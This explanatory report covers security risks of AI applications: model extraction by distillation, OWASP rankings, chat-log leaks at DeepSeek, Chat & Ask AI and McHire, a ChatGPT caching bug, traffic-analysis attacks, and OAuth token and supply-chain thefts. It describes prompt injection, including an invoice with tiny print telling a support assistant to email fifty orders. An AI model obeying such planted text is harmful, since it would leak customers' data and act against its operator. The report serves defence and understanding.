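# Model stealing and conventional cyberattacks on AI applications

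## What AI applications consist of and what can be stolen from them

An AI application is software that lets people use an artificial-intelligence model without handling the model itself. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are the most familiar kind. Others include assistants built into e-mail and office programs, and workflow tools that combine model calls with other programs and accounts to carry out a task automatically. Most AI applications now run on large language models, which take in text and continue it one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. What such a model has learned is stored in its weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers that the developer adjusts during training and that determine what the model writes.

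Attackers can steal from an AI application in two ways. They can break in, using methods long used against websites and company networks, and take users' data, credentials or money. They can also use the application as customers, ask the model a large number of questions and build a copy of it from the answers. The second kind of theft harms the developer, who paid for the original model.

### The AI stack

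Engineers call layers of technology that depend on one another a "stack". *The AI Tech Stack* (Walden and Lynch, 2025), a primer for policymakers from the Paladin Global Institute, describes five layers. The bottom layer is the data used for training. The model is the trained system. Infrastructure is the data centres, chips, networks and power that run it. People use the model through the application layer, which can be a chat window, a dashboard or an API (the interface through which a program sends requests to a model and receives its answers). Governance, the fifth layer, consists of the laws, policies and security rules that apply to the other four.

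Walden and Lynch also assign risks to layers. They put prompt injection (explained below) and the exploitation of APIs under the application layer, model theft under the model layer, and the hijacking of computing resources under infrastructure. Placing model theft under the model layer fairly describes what the thief obtains, but it can mislead about the access the thief needs, because someone who copies a model by querying it never gets past the application layer.

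They also name the data and model layers as the most important to secure, which makes sense as a ranking by value. But attackers choose where to break in by how easy it is, and IBM's survey figures, discussed below, suggest that the easiest ways in are the application layer and the cloud set-up around it.

### One request through a support assistant

Suppose a furniture retailer called Larkfield runs a customer-support assistant on its website. Larkfield has no model of its own and pays to use a developer's. A customer writes that her table arrived with a cracked leg, gives the order number and asks for $80 back.

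Her browser holds the conversation on the screen and a cookie, a small file that shows Larkfield's site that she has logged in. An attacker who copies the cookie can pose as her and read her address and past orders. The cookie exposes only her data, but the rest of the system holds data on all customers.

The message goes to Larkfield's application server, which assembles the prompt, the full text that the model will receive. The customer's complaint is only a small part of the prompt. The server puts Larkfield's written instructions before the complaint, telling the model to be polite, ask for a photograph, and approve refunds below $100 without calling a human. A competitor might want those instructions because they took weeks to get right, and a fraudster would want to know the $100 limit. Google's *Secure AI Development Primer* warns that such hidden text can leak through the model's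 answers.

The server also stores two kinds of secret, API keys and access tokens. Larkfield's API key is a string of characters that identifies the company to the developer as the paying customer. Anyone who has the key can use the service, and the developer will bill Larkfield for it. An access token is a credential that lets one application act on a user's account in another without the password. Larkfield's server holds tokens for the company's order system, mailbox and payment processor.

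Before it contacts the model, the server searches a document store for passages relevant to the complaint, such as the returns policy, and adds them to the prompt. This is usually called retrieval-augmented generation. Companies tend to put a lot in these stores. If Larkfield's includes supplier contracts or notes on earlier disputes, an intruder can read those too, and perhaps so can a customer who asks the assistant the right question.

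Then the server sends the prompt, with the API key, to the developer's model API. The developer's machines split the text into tokens, run the model and return an answer, and the developer charges for the tokens in both the prompt and the answer. A thief can take computing time and the model's behaviour here, and both are worth money. Someone with Larkfield's key can use the computing time or resell it. Every answer is a sample of how the model handles a problem, and a large enough collection can be used to train another model. The weights stay on the developer's machines. Google contrasts this arrangement with a packaged model, which the developer ships inside an application or a device, and which an attacker can take simply by getting access to the files.

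The model's answer may include a request for action, in this case an $80 refund on the order. The server carries out the request in the connected account, using the token for the payment processor. A thief who steals that token can use it directly. Without it, he can try to make the assistant use it for him through prompt injection, which means planting text in what a model reads so that it follows the attacker's instructions. This works because the model receives its instructions and the material it has to read as a single text and can't reliably tell them apart. Google compares it to SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. An attacker targeting Larkfield might attach an invoice to a complaint, with a line in tiny print telling the assistant to email him the last fifty orders.

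Last, the server writes the exchange to a log so that Larkfield's engineers can trace faults. Google points out that prompts to a language model can be much longer than ordinary web queries and may contain e-mails or code. It adds that logs can include material from connected services such as calendars, and that the API provider may keep its own log. The complaint about the table leg may now exist in three places, two of which the customer can't see. The logs are the obvious target for an attacker who wants conversations in bulk.

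### Intrusion and extraction

In an intrusion, an attacker reaches data or functions that the owner never meant him to have. He may do this by defeating an access control, a mechanism that limits who can reach what, such as a password, firewall or permission setting. Often, he finds that nobody switched the control on. Taking Larkfield's logs, API key or tokens is an intrusion, and so is breaking in through a flaw in a workflow tool.

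Model extraction, or model stealing, means copying a model's parameters or behaviour by querying it, using access that the developer granted. The copier opens an account, pays and sends queries. Firewalls and passwords do not prevent this, because the copier has valid credentials and uses the API as other customers do. Each request can look ordinary. The developer objects to the number of requests and to how the copier later uses the answers, on machines the developer cannot see.

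A model can be copied through its interface either by calculating some of its parameters from its answers or by training a second model on those answers. The second method is called distillation. The model that gives the answers is the teacher, and the model that learns from them is the student. Distillation is ordinary engineering when the teacher's owner permits it, and developers use it to make small, cheap models from their own large ones. Distillation without permission is called illicit distillation, and it was the method used in the large copying campaigns of 2024 to 2026.

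Stealing the file of weights is different from both. It is an intrusion, whether a hacker gets into the developer's storage or an employee takes the file, and ordinary security is the right defence. The thief gets the exact model and can run it at once, given the hardware, whereas a distilled student only approximates its teacher and costs money to train. A thief who breaks into Larkfield cannot get the weights, because Larkfield never had them.

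An attack can combine model stealing and conventional cyberattacks. Someone who steals Larkfield's API key commits an intrusion, and if he then uses the key to collect training data, he is also extracting the developer's model at Larkfield's expense. Cancelling the key stops the collection, but he keeps the answers he already has. Prompt injection is hard to classify because the attacker types into a box that is open to the public. But it usually gives him data or actions he had no right to, so it belongs with conventional cyberattacks.

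The distinction also applies to defences. For models behind an API, Google recommends authentication and rate limits, which cap the number of requests a customer may send in a given time. Rate limits can slow extraction, but someone copying the model can still gather a large set of answers by being patient or using many accounts.

### Where security lists put model theft

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes a ranked list of the ten most serious risks to applications that use language models, which many security teams work from. Model Theft had its own entry, in tenth place, in OWASP (2023), which defined it as unauthorised access to proprietary models, or copying or removing them. The fuller text of that entry, OWASP's *LLM10*, groups together a hacker who gets into the model repository, a disgruntled employee who leaks the files, and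 a customer who queries the API to build a "shadow model". It notes that in the last case vague prompts produce useless answers, some answers are false, and the attacker ends up with only a partial replica.

The 2025 edition dropped the entry and moved extraction into a broader one, *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*. OWASP defines this entry by its cause, which is an application that lets users run the model excessively and without control. Of its seven examples, "Model Extraction via API" and "Functional Model Replication" describe copying, while most of the others concern overloading the service or running up its bill. The grouping is practical because rate limits and close monitoring of use help against all of these. But it fits copying imperfectly, since a copier who spreads the work over months and many accounts may never consume anything to excess. None of the seven examples is a plain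 break-in to where the weights are stored, although the entry still recommends access controls on model repositories.

OWASP (2026) published the current edition of its LLM Top 10 in August. Unbounded Consumption has risen from tenth place to sixth and, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, still covers the theft of intellectual property through model cloning. The things worth stealing in Larkfield's assistant fall under at least five of the ten entries. The ranks given here come from Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's summary.

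| What the attacker is after | Entry in the 2026 list | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations, customer records, keys left in the prompt | Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2 |
| Actions in connected accounts | Excessive Agency | 3 |
| Paid computing time, the model's behaviour | Unbounded Consumption | 6 |
| Written instructions | Hidden Context Exposure | 8 |
| Contents of the document store | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 9 |

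Prompt injection, which can lead to several of these risks, ranks first on OWASP's list. OWASP advises developers to assume that outsiders can discover an application's written instructions, and to put nothing in them that must stay secret.

The climb to sixth place is poor evidence that copying has become more common. Earlier editions rested on the judgement of practitioners. According to Invicti, OWASP based the 2026 ranking three-quarters on a vote of practitioners and one-quarter on a set of incidents. The 7,714 incidents came from public vulnerability databases, and 6,639 of them had enough detail to classify. These databases chiefly record software flaws, and a customer who copies a model through its API does not exploit a flaw that would be recorded there. Invicti attributes the climb to cost, because an attacker can trigger very expensive computation for almost nothing, especially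 with models that reason at length before they answer.

Based on incident counts alone, prompt injection would have fallen out of OWASP's top ten. OWASP attributes the low counts to teams working hard to prevent it, so that fewer clean exploits reach the databases. That may well be right, but the counts would also be low if practitioners overrated the danger.

### What IBM's breach survey can show

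The most widely quoted figures on break-ins come from an annual study that the Ponemon Institute conducts and IBM sponsors and analyses. In IBM (2025), 13% of organisations reported a breach of AI models or applications, and another 8% did not know whether they had had one. Of those breached, 97% had no AI access controls in place. In the next edition, IBM (2026), the share with an AI breach was more than 20%. The most common causes were compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins (27%) and misconfigured cloud systems (27%). The share without proper AI access controls was 92%, according to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), which also found similar incident rates for open-source models and models from outside vendors.

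All 602 organisations in the 2026 sample had suffered a data breach of some kind between March 2025 and February 2026. The 20% is therefore a share of breached organisations, not the chance that an ordinary company will lose data through its AI assistant. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) reports that the sample covers breaches of between 2,590 and 115,380 records, which leaves out the very largest. The rise from 13% may reflect more attacks, wider use of AI, or more attention to AI in breach investigations.

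Interpreting the 92% requires knowing how common access controls were overall. IBM reports that 40% of all the organisations used them on AI models and data. If both questions measured the same thing, roughly 30% of the organisations without controls had an AI breach, compared with about 4% of those with them. Part of this large gap could be hindsight, since a company that has just lost data through its AI system is likely to conclude that its controls were not proper ones. IBM also sells security products, including on the page that carries the figure.

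The finding about causes is more useful, though it rests on only about 33 cases (27% of some 120 affected organisations). It suggests that attackers mostly reach AI applications through the systems around the model, the same servers, plug-ins and cloud settings that Larkfield depends on. The survey is much less useful on extraction, because a developer whose customer copies a model through the API has no break-in to report. Such copying could become common without changing IBM's percentages.

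## How users' conversations leak from chat applications

A conversation with Larkfield's assistant appears in the customer's browser, crosses the internet, passes through a server and is recorded in at least one log. Some conversations leak through an application's suppliers, or because an AI company passes its customers' chats to a rival's model. Others leak from the application itself, through storage that anyone can open, a missing check on who may read a record, or a bug that sends one user's data to another. Even if the application has none of these flaws, an eavesdropper on the network can learn something from the size and timing of the encrypted answer.

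### Storage open to the internet

In January 2025, just after the Chinese company DeepSeek had become famous for its reasoning model R1, the cloud-security company Wiz examined DeepSeek's systems from outside. Wiz listed about 30 publicly reachable DeepSeek addresses. Most looked harmless, such as the chatbot page and the API documentation, but two led to a database that required no password. Wiz found the database in a few minutes, and anyone else who looked could have done the same.

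The database held logs like the one Larkfield's server keeps. One table contained over a million entries going back to 6 January, with chat messages and API keys in plain text. A visitor could control the database as well as read it. Wiz thinks a visitor might also have been able to copy passwords and files from the server, depending on how DeepSeek had configured it, but did not try. DeepSeek closed the database promptly after Wiz reported it, and the general press had covered the story by the end of the month, for example in Fortune (2025).

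The million is a count of log entries. One question to a chatbot can produce several entries, and some entries record only activity on the company's own machines, so the figure doesn't show how many people or conversations the log covered.

A password on the database or a firewall rule that admitted only DeepSeek's own servers would have stopped this. Both are standard features that cost almost nothing to switch on, but they require some ongoing work. Developers have to connect through a private network, which slows them a little, and somebody has to keep searching for forgotten machines. One of DeepSeek's two addresses began with "dev", which suggests a development server, and companies easily lose track of those.

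A year later, a much larger exposure came to light at Chat & Ask AI, a phone app that claims more than 50 million users. The app has no model of its own and passes questions to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, as the user prefers. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* reports that a researcher who goes by Harry could reach 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. He copied and analysed a sample of a million messages from 60,000 users. The files contained each user's complete chat history, the time of each chat, the chosen model and the name the user had given the chatbot. They also included linked data from other apps by the same company, Codeway, according to Digital Watch's *Security flaw reveals AI chat histories at scale*.

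Codeway kept the chats in Google Firebase, a ready-made storage service for mobile apps. Firebase can distinguish logged-in users from other people, but 404 Media explains that Firebase's default settings make it easy for anyone to become a logged-in user. If the developer's rules let every logged-in user read everything, requiring a login does not protect the chats. Developers can prevent this by writing rules that refuse all requests by default and let each user open only their own files. Writing and testing these rules takes time, and a rule that is too strict locks out paying customers, so developers are tempted to leave the rules loose.

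Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users* dates Harry's warning to 20 January 2026 and reports that Codeway corrected all its apps within hours, so the repair can't have been hard. Harry also tested 200 iPhone apps and found the same flaw in 103. He chose which apps to test, so the share across the whole App Store may be higher or lower.

An app of this kind keeps its own copy of users' chats, and the security of the model developer's servers doesn't protect that copy. People who picked Claude or ChatGPT inside the app may have assumed that Anthropic or OpenAI was protecting their chats.

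In October 2026 the news site Cybernews found another such exposure, an open storage bucket (a kind of online folder) belonging to 302.ai, which gives access to many companies' models. *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports 17.6 million files, while *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files* (Fadilpašić, 2026) gives a slightly higher number in its headline. Cybernews counted more than 144,000 chat logs with personal information, roughly one file in 120, so the total size of the leak is a poor measure of how much private conversation was in the bucket. Cybernews did not confirm any malicious access, but this doesn't rule it out, because copying files from an open bucket requires no break-in and may leave little evidence.

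### Missing checks on who may read a record

An application that requires a login can still show one customer another's data. Suppose Larkfield's customer asks about order 10482. The server has to confirm both that she has logged in and that the order is hers. If the programmer forgot the second check, she can type 10481 and read another customer's order. Engineers call this flaw an insecure direct object reference, or IDOR. According to Communications of the ACM, it lets a user reach or change information by guessing or altering a number or link.

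The best-known case in an AI application is McHire, a recruiting service that 90% of McDonald's franchisees use. Its chatbot, Olivia, made by Paradox.ai, takes applicants' contact details, asks which shifts they can work and sends them to a personality test. Security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry spent a few hours examining the service in June 2025 and described what they found in *Would you like an IDOR with that?*, on ian.sh. They first applied for a job and tried prompt injection on Olivia, but this failed, apparently because the bot could give only prepared answers.

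Carroll and Curry got in through the ordinary login page, which accepted "123456" as both user name and password. This made them administrators of a test restaurant that Paradox.ai had set up. That access alone exposed nobody, since the restaurant's only employees worked for Paradox.ai. But when they applied for a job there, their application received a record number slightly above 64 million, and McHire returned other people's records when they requested lower numbers. A record could include the applicant's name, e-mail address, phone number, address and stage in the hiring process. It also included a token that let an outsider log in as the applicant and read the raw chat.

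Newspapers and websites reported 64 million exposed applicants, and Krebs on Security (2025) wrote of 64 million records with names, e-mail addresses and phone numbers. The number comes from the record counter and is an upper limit on the records within reach. Carroll and Curry did not download all of these records or count the people in them. Paradox.ai's *Responsible Security Update* (2025) states that most of the records were chat interactions without personal information and not tied to any candidate. It adds that the two men retrieved seven records, which held five people's personal details. It is not known how many of the 64 million records described a real applicant.

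Paradox.ai says that only the researchers viewed candidates' information, but the evidence it offers concerns the test account. It is confident that nobody but the researchers used that account, which no one had logged in to since 2019. However, Carroll and Curry write that anyone with a McHire account and access to an inbox could have reached the same records, and restaurants all over the country have such accounts. To rule out earlier snooping, Paradox.ai would have to examine requests from all those accounts.

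The most important control here is for the server to check, on every request, that the restaurant asking for a record owns it. The check takes little computing, but programmers must remember to include it everywhere the application hands out data, and a single omission can expose records. Automated tests that log in as one customer and ask for another's records can catch omissions, but programmers have to write those too. Long random record numbers make guessing impractical, but they don't help once a number leaks through a link or a log. Closing the test account would have kept these two researchers out and required only an occasional review of old accounts, but restaurants could still have exploited the flaw. Paradox.ai had paid for penetration tests, in which hired experts attack a system to find its faults, but none of the tests had found this flaw.

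Paradox.ai disabled the password less than two hours after the researchers' first message on 30 June, and confirmed the next evening that the repair was complete.

### Answers delivered to the wrong user

On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of strangers' conversations in their own chat history. The cause was a bug in redis-py, an open-source library, not an attack. OpenAI took the service offline and later published an unusually detailed account of the bug.

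ChatGPT's servers kept frequently used account data in a cache, a fast temporary store, so that they did not have to query the main database for each request. To save time, they also reused a pool of open connections to the cache. Each connection worked like a pair of queues, one for requests and one for answers, and the server treated the next answer as the reply to the request it had just sent.

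Suppose Ana opens her account page. The server takes a connection to the cache from a pool and sends a request for Ana's data. Something cancels the request before the answer arrives, perhaps because Ana has closed the page. The server stops waiting and puts the connection back in the pool, but the cache still answers, so Ana's data sits unread in the connection. Then Ben opens his account page, and the server picks the same connection. It sends a request for Ben's data but reads the first answer in the queue, which is Ana's.

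Usually the leftover answer was the wrong type of data, and Ben would have seen only an error message. When the type matched, the server accepted the answer as valid and showed it to him. Cancelled requests were rare enough for the fault to go unnoticed until 1 a.m. Pacific time that Monday, when OpenAI made a server change that caused a surge of cancellations.

Besides the titles, a user may have seen the first message of someone else's new conversation. OpenAI also found that the bug may have exposed payment information of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. This included names, e-mail and payment addresses, and the type, expiry date and last four digits of credit cards, but never the full card number. OpenAI believes that extremely few subscribers' details actually reached a stranger, because the stranger had to open a misdirected confirmation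 e-mail or visit a particular account page during those hours.

Passwords and encryption don't prevent a fault like this, because Ben had logged in properly and asked only for his own data. The server would have caught it by labelling each cached item with its owner's identity and checking that the label matched the user before sending anything. OpenAI added such checks afterwards. They use a little memory and add one comparison per request. Engineers in a hurry leave them out because they look redundant as long as everything else works. Another remedy is to discard any connection whose request someone has cancelled, though the server then has to open a new one.

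### What an eavesdropper learns from encrypted traffic

Browsers and chat applications encrypt what they send, so someone who taps the line between Larkfield's customer and the assistant cannot read the words, but can still see the size and timing of each packet. With the usual encryption methods, an encrypted packet is as long as the original plus a constant, so its size reveals the length of the text. This hardly matters for a web page that arrives in large blocks. Chatbots, however, usually stream their answers, sending each token as soon as the model produces it so that the user does not have to wait. If each packet carries one token, the packet sizes reveal the token lengths. The answer "Your refund is approved" would appear on the line as packets for words of 4, 6, 2 and 8 letters.

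Researchers at Ben Gurion University exploited this in 2024 by training a language model to guess sentences from the lengths of their tokens. They reconstructed 27% of responses and inferred the topic of 53%, according to the summary in *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026). Cloudflare, an internet-infrastructure company that also runs AI services, worked with them on a fix that pads each token with random text so that packet size no longer matches the token's length.

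Some providers already sent several tokens per packet, which disrupts attempts to guess individual words. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025), by two Microsoft researchers, tested whether packet sizes and the pauses between packets still revealed a conversation's topic. The researchers chose the legality of money laundering as the topic. They had a language model write 100 versions of a question about it, sent each version 100 times to the model they were testing, and mixed these with up to 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They did this for 28 commercially available models, recorded the encrypted traffic and trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering conversations. They then tested the classifiers on versions of the question that were not in the training data.

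Such a classifier can be measured by its precision, the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and its recall, the share of conversations about the topic that it flags. A more cautious classifier usually has higher precision and lower recall. The study's main measure, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), averages precision over all levels of recall, and a perfect score is 100%. McDonald and Bar Or put random guessing at about 50%. In their results table, 17 of the 28 models score above 97%, although they write in the text that the same 17 score above 98%.

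These scores come from data in which nearly half the conversations were about money laundering. A real eavesdropper would encounter the topic much less often, so McDonald and Bar Or also projected the precision when only one conversation is on the target topic among 10,000 others. A few of their results show the difference.

| Model and host | AUPRC | Projected precision at 20% recall | Projected precision at 50% recall |
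|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 99.4% | 100% | 100% |
| o1-mini (OpenAI) | 98.9% | 100% | 10.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic) | 91.2% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o (Microsoft) | 90.1% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Nova Lite (Amazon) | 71.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Microsoft (2025) concluded that an internet provider or a government could reliably identify people who ask about a chosen subject. For 17 models, it projected 100% precision at 5 to 20% recall, but warned that these projections are limited by the amount and variety of its data.

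The warning deserves more weight than the conclusion. A projected precision of 100% means that the classifier raised no false alarms in the test. But the test had at most 11,716 unrelated questions, and some of those were used for training. Even a perfect record on all 11,716 would be consistent with a true rate of one false alarm in about 4,000. At that rate, someone who watched a million conversations, 100 of them about money laundering, would flag 20 of those 100 and about 250 unrelated ones, so only about 7% of the flags would be correct. A secret police force might still find a list of 270 conversations very useful, and it could shorten the list by watching the same people again.

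McDonald and Bar Or began warning providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had fixes in place in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined to act, and several never replied. OpenAI and Microsoft now add random text of varying length to the responses they stream. For GPT-4o mini on Microsoft's service, this lowered the attack's AUPRC from 97.5% to 92.9%. That drop may matter more than its size suggests, because the table shows that a score in the low nineties can come with a very large number of false alarms when the topic is rare. McDonald and Bar Or judge that the remaining risk is probably not a practical one with present techniques.

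Padding uses some extra bandwidth. The other two defenses tested have more noticeable drawbacks. Sending tokens in groups of five makes the text appear in jerks, and it lowered the attack's score against OpenAI's GPT-4o mini only from 98.2% to 94.8%, though the score fell further for most other models. Injecting fake packets lowered the score for GPT-4o mini from 98.1% to 93.3% and doubled or tripled the traffic. A provider could also stop streaming and send the whole answer at once, which hides the timing of the tokens completely, but users would see nothing until the model had finished.

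Later research suggests that padding does not fully prevent these leaks. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to tell from the answer's traffic which of six kinds of request a user had made, such as a summary, a piece of code or a logic puzzle. The classifiers were right 67% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. Accuracy was still 59% without packet sizes and 60% without timing, so a provider that hides only one of the two does not prevent most of the leak. However, the conditions favoured the eavesdropper, because the team ran the models on its own server and the classifiers had only six options. In *NetEcho*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) report recovering about 70% of the information in conversations with medical and legal applications, some of which had defences in place, after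 collecting example conversations from the same applications.

iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* found no indication that anyone had used Whisper Leak outside the laboratory. Listening leaves no trace on the provider's servers, so there may never be an indication. Still, the eavesdropper needs a position on the victim's network and gets a guess about the topic, whereas a visitor to DeepSeek's database needed a browser and got the text. For most users careless storage is the greater danger. Someone who lives under a government that controls the internet providers has better reason to worry about traffic analysis.

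### Confidences and retention

Except for traffic analysis, which depends on streaming, these flaws are older than chatbots and also occur in online shops and hospital portals. AI applications differ in the content that leaks. The designer of a form knows roughly how sensitive the answers will be because the form asks for particular items, but users can type anything into a chat box, and the chatbot's replies encourage them to continue. In the messages from Chat & Ask AI, people had asked about suicide and making drugs, and Enterprise Security Tech describes many users as treating the app as a private therapist, journal or confidant. These examples don't show what share of chats is so intimate, because journalists pick the most striking messages. But the operator can't separate the intimate chats in advance, so it has to protect all of them as it would medical records.

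Leaked conversations are also harder to remedy than leaked API keys or bank cards, which can be canceled or replaced, because nobody can withdraw what a user wrote about her marriage. Removing her name from a complete leaked history may not protect her either, because a year of chats is likely to mention her employer, her town and her children.

The longer an operator keeps conversations, the more of them a break-in can expose. If Larkfield's assistant handles 500 conversations a day and the company deletes them after 30 days, an intruder finds 15,000. If the company keeps them for three years, the intruder finds nearly 550,000, including those of customers who stopped buying from Larkfield long ago. The oldest records in DeepSeek's open table dated from a little over three weeks before Wiz described it, while Codeway's exposed data went back to each user's first message. Deleting old conversations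 is one of the few measures that limit the harm from a flaw nobody has found yet, though it doesn't make a break-in less likely.

Deleting conversations early also has drawbacks. Users like to return to old conversations, engineers need examples of failures in order to fix them, and the law may require a company to keep some records. Logs also help after an incident. OpenAI used its logs to work out whose data the caching bug had affected, and Paradox.ai relied on records going back to 2019 to show that no one else had entered the test account. To find out who opened which record, a company needs only the account, the record number and the time. It can keep these for years and delete the text of the chat much sooner, unless the user has asked the application to save it.

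Users have little way to check what an operator deletes. *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) describes how the security researcher HD Moore tested this from outside, in a study for the security firm Dragos between July and November 2026. Moore sent about two million prompts to AI services. Each contained a different fake secret, such as a password or a web address that he controlled, and went to only one provider, so any later attempt to use the secret showed where it had leaked. He found that three providers had been breached without knowing it and that services had ignored privacy settings. A setting that turns off conversation storage therefore protects the user only if the company, and every company it passes the text to, honours it.

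## Stolen credentials, connected accounts and compromised suppliers

Larkfield's server stores credentials (its access tokens and API key) as well as conversations. A thief who copies a credential, unlike one who copies a conversation, can keep reading new messages, issue refunds or run up bills until somebody cancels the credential. In several of the best-documented thefts of 2025 and 2026, attackers took credentials from a supplier that had stored them for its customers.

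### How an access token works

Most services issue access tokens through a standard called OAuth. Suppose Larkfield's office manager connects the assistant to the company mailbox. She clicks "Connect", and her browser opens the mail provider's own login page, where she enters her password and a code from her phone. The provider then lists the permissions the assistant is requesting, such as reading or sending messages. These permissions are the token's scope. When she clicks "Allow", the provider issues tokens to the assistant, which never receives her password. Vishal Agarwal, writing for the security vendor Averlon, explains that the application then keeps the tokens on its own server so it can act for the user later.

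The assistant usually has two tokens. It sends the access token with every request, and that token typically expires after about an hour. The refresh token lasts much longer, and the assistant exchanges it for a new access token whenever the old one expires, so the manager doesn't have to log in again every hour. Renewal usually also requires a secret belonging to the application, but an intruder who has reached the server where the tokens are stored may well find that secret there too.

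The mail provider checks the password and the phone code once, when the manager approves the connection. Afterwards it checks only that the token is valid and covers the request. It can't ask for a code each time, because the assistant may be answering a complaint at 3 a.m., when nobody is there to enter one. Most services accept a token from whoever presents it. A thief with a copy therefore needs neither the password nor the phone, and changing the password does not always cancel the token.

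The token's scope and expiry limit what he can do with it. If it covers only reading the complaints mailbox, he can't send messages in Larkfield's name, and if it expires on Friday, he can't use it after that. Both limits also inconvenience honest users, because a narrow scope means some features don't work until the user approves more access, and a short lifetime means more logins. Application makers therefore tend to ask for broad, long-lasting permissions.

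### The Salesloft Drift theft

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential buyers. It belongs to Salesloft, which makes software for sales teams. Many of Drift's customers had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep records of clients, sales and support cases, so Drift held tokens for their Salesforce accounts.

According to the notices in Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the intruders had access to the company's account on GitHub, a service that stores code, from March to June 2025. They downloaded code, added a guest user and set up workflows. They then entered Drift's environment at Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud provider, and took the OAuth tokens of Drift's customers.

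SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) attributes the intruders' move from GitHub to AWS to Salesloft's habit of keeping deployment secrets in GitHub, which meant that anyone who controlled its GitHub account could get into AWS. In September, CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not yet described how the intruders got into either system. A later summary by Mandiant, the Google-owned firm that investigated for Salesloft, partly supports SpecterOps' explanation. Mandiant found that the intruders had used GitHub personal access tokens to look for secrets, and had copied secrets and code, but did not explain in the summary how they obtained the tokens.

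The intruders used the customers' tokens from 8 to 18 August. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives Google's description of what they did inside the Salesforce accounts. They first counted the records of client accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases, then exported them in bulk, with one query set to return up to 10,000 cases at a time. Afterwards they searched the exported data for passwords, AWS keys (which begin with the letters AKIA) and access tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. People asking for technical help often paste passwords or keys into support cases.

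Google concluded that the intruders mainly wanted credentials. If so, they took the customer records mostly to look for keys to other systems, and an organisation that lost only routine records could still face a second break-in. The intruders deleted their query jobs to hide what they had done, but the logs survived, so customers could check them.

The usual figure for the victims comes from Google, which told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. But neither Google's advisory nor Salesloft's notices give a count of organisations that actually lost data.

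On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app store. Salesloft said, incorrectly, that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the intruders had also taken tokens for Drift Email and had used them on 9 August to read e-mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as compromised. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and restored it on 16 September. Customers who had connected other programs to Drift with API keys had to revoke those keys themselves.

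The intruders did not need a flaw in Salesforce's own software. SpecterOps says customers had extended their trust to Salesloft's cloud, and most probably had not realized it.

The customers could have limited the theft by accepting Drift's tokens only from Drift's own network addresses, which Salesloft publishes. Of the 20 suspicious addresses that Google listed, 18 were exit points of Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. With this restriction, Salesforce would have refused requests from them. Intruders inside Drift's cloud environment might still have sent requests from there, though with more risk that Salesloft would notice. Someone also has to update the list of allowed addresses whenever the supplier changes them, or the connection breaks.

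Salesloft could have stopped the theft earlier by keeping secrets out of its code. According to *Commitment to Customer Security*, a post by its community manager (BrynjaHill, 2025), the company has since introduced controls to keep them out. It has also abolished personal access tokens for its source code because they let people bypass the company login.

### Mixpanel and OpenAI's API customers

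A supplier can expose customers even if it holds none of their credentials. OpenAI used the analytics firm Mixpanel to study how people used the website where developers manage their API accounts. According to SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users' account data* (2025), hackers got into some of Mixpanel's systems with a phishing text message, which Mixpanel detected on 8 November 2025. The hackers exported a set of customer data, and Mixpanel gave OpenAI a copy on 25 November. OpenAI announced the breach the next day.

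OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) says the data may have included the name and e-mail address on the account, the user's approximate location, browser and operating system, referring websites, and user or organisation IDs. The data did not include chats, API requests, usage data, passwords, API keys, login tokens, payment details or government IDs. OpenAI at first described the people affected as API users. In December it added a limited number of ChatGPT users who had sent requests to its help centre or logged in to the developer site.

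The stolen data can help attackers with phishing, though it doesn't give them access to accounts. A developer may believe an e-mail warning that her API key is about to expire if it includes her correct name and organisation number. OpenAI warned of such messages and said it had found no evidence of effects outside Mixpanel's systems.

OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and began wider reviews of its suppliers. Sending Mixpanel less data would have been a cheaper control. An analytics firm can count how many visitors reach a page, and how many return, using a random number for each visitor. If the data had contained no names or e-mail addresses, the thief would have had far less to use. OpenAI's staff would, however, have had to look up the number in their own records to identify a visitor.

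### Tampered packages

Programmers build AI applications largely from packages, ready-made pieces of code that they download from public collections. One such package, LiteLLM, lets an application send requests to hundreds of models through a single interface. An application that uses it is therefore likely to have access to API keys for several developers' models.

On 24 March 2026 an attacker published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public package repository for Python. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) attributes this to an earlier compromise of Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran as part of its release process. The attacker apparently stole a maintainer's credentials and uploaded the files directly to PyPI, so anyone inspecting the public source code would have found nothing wrong.

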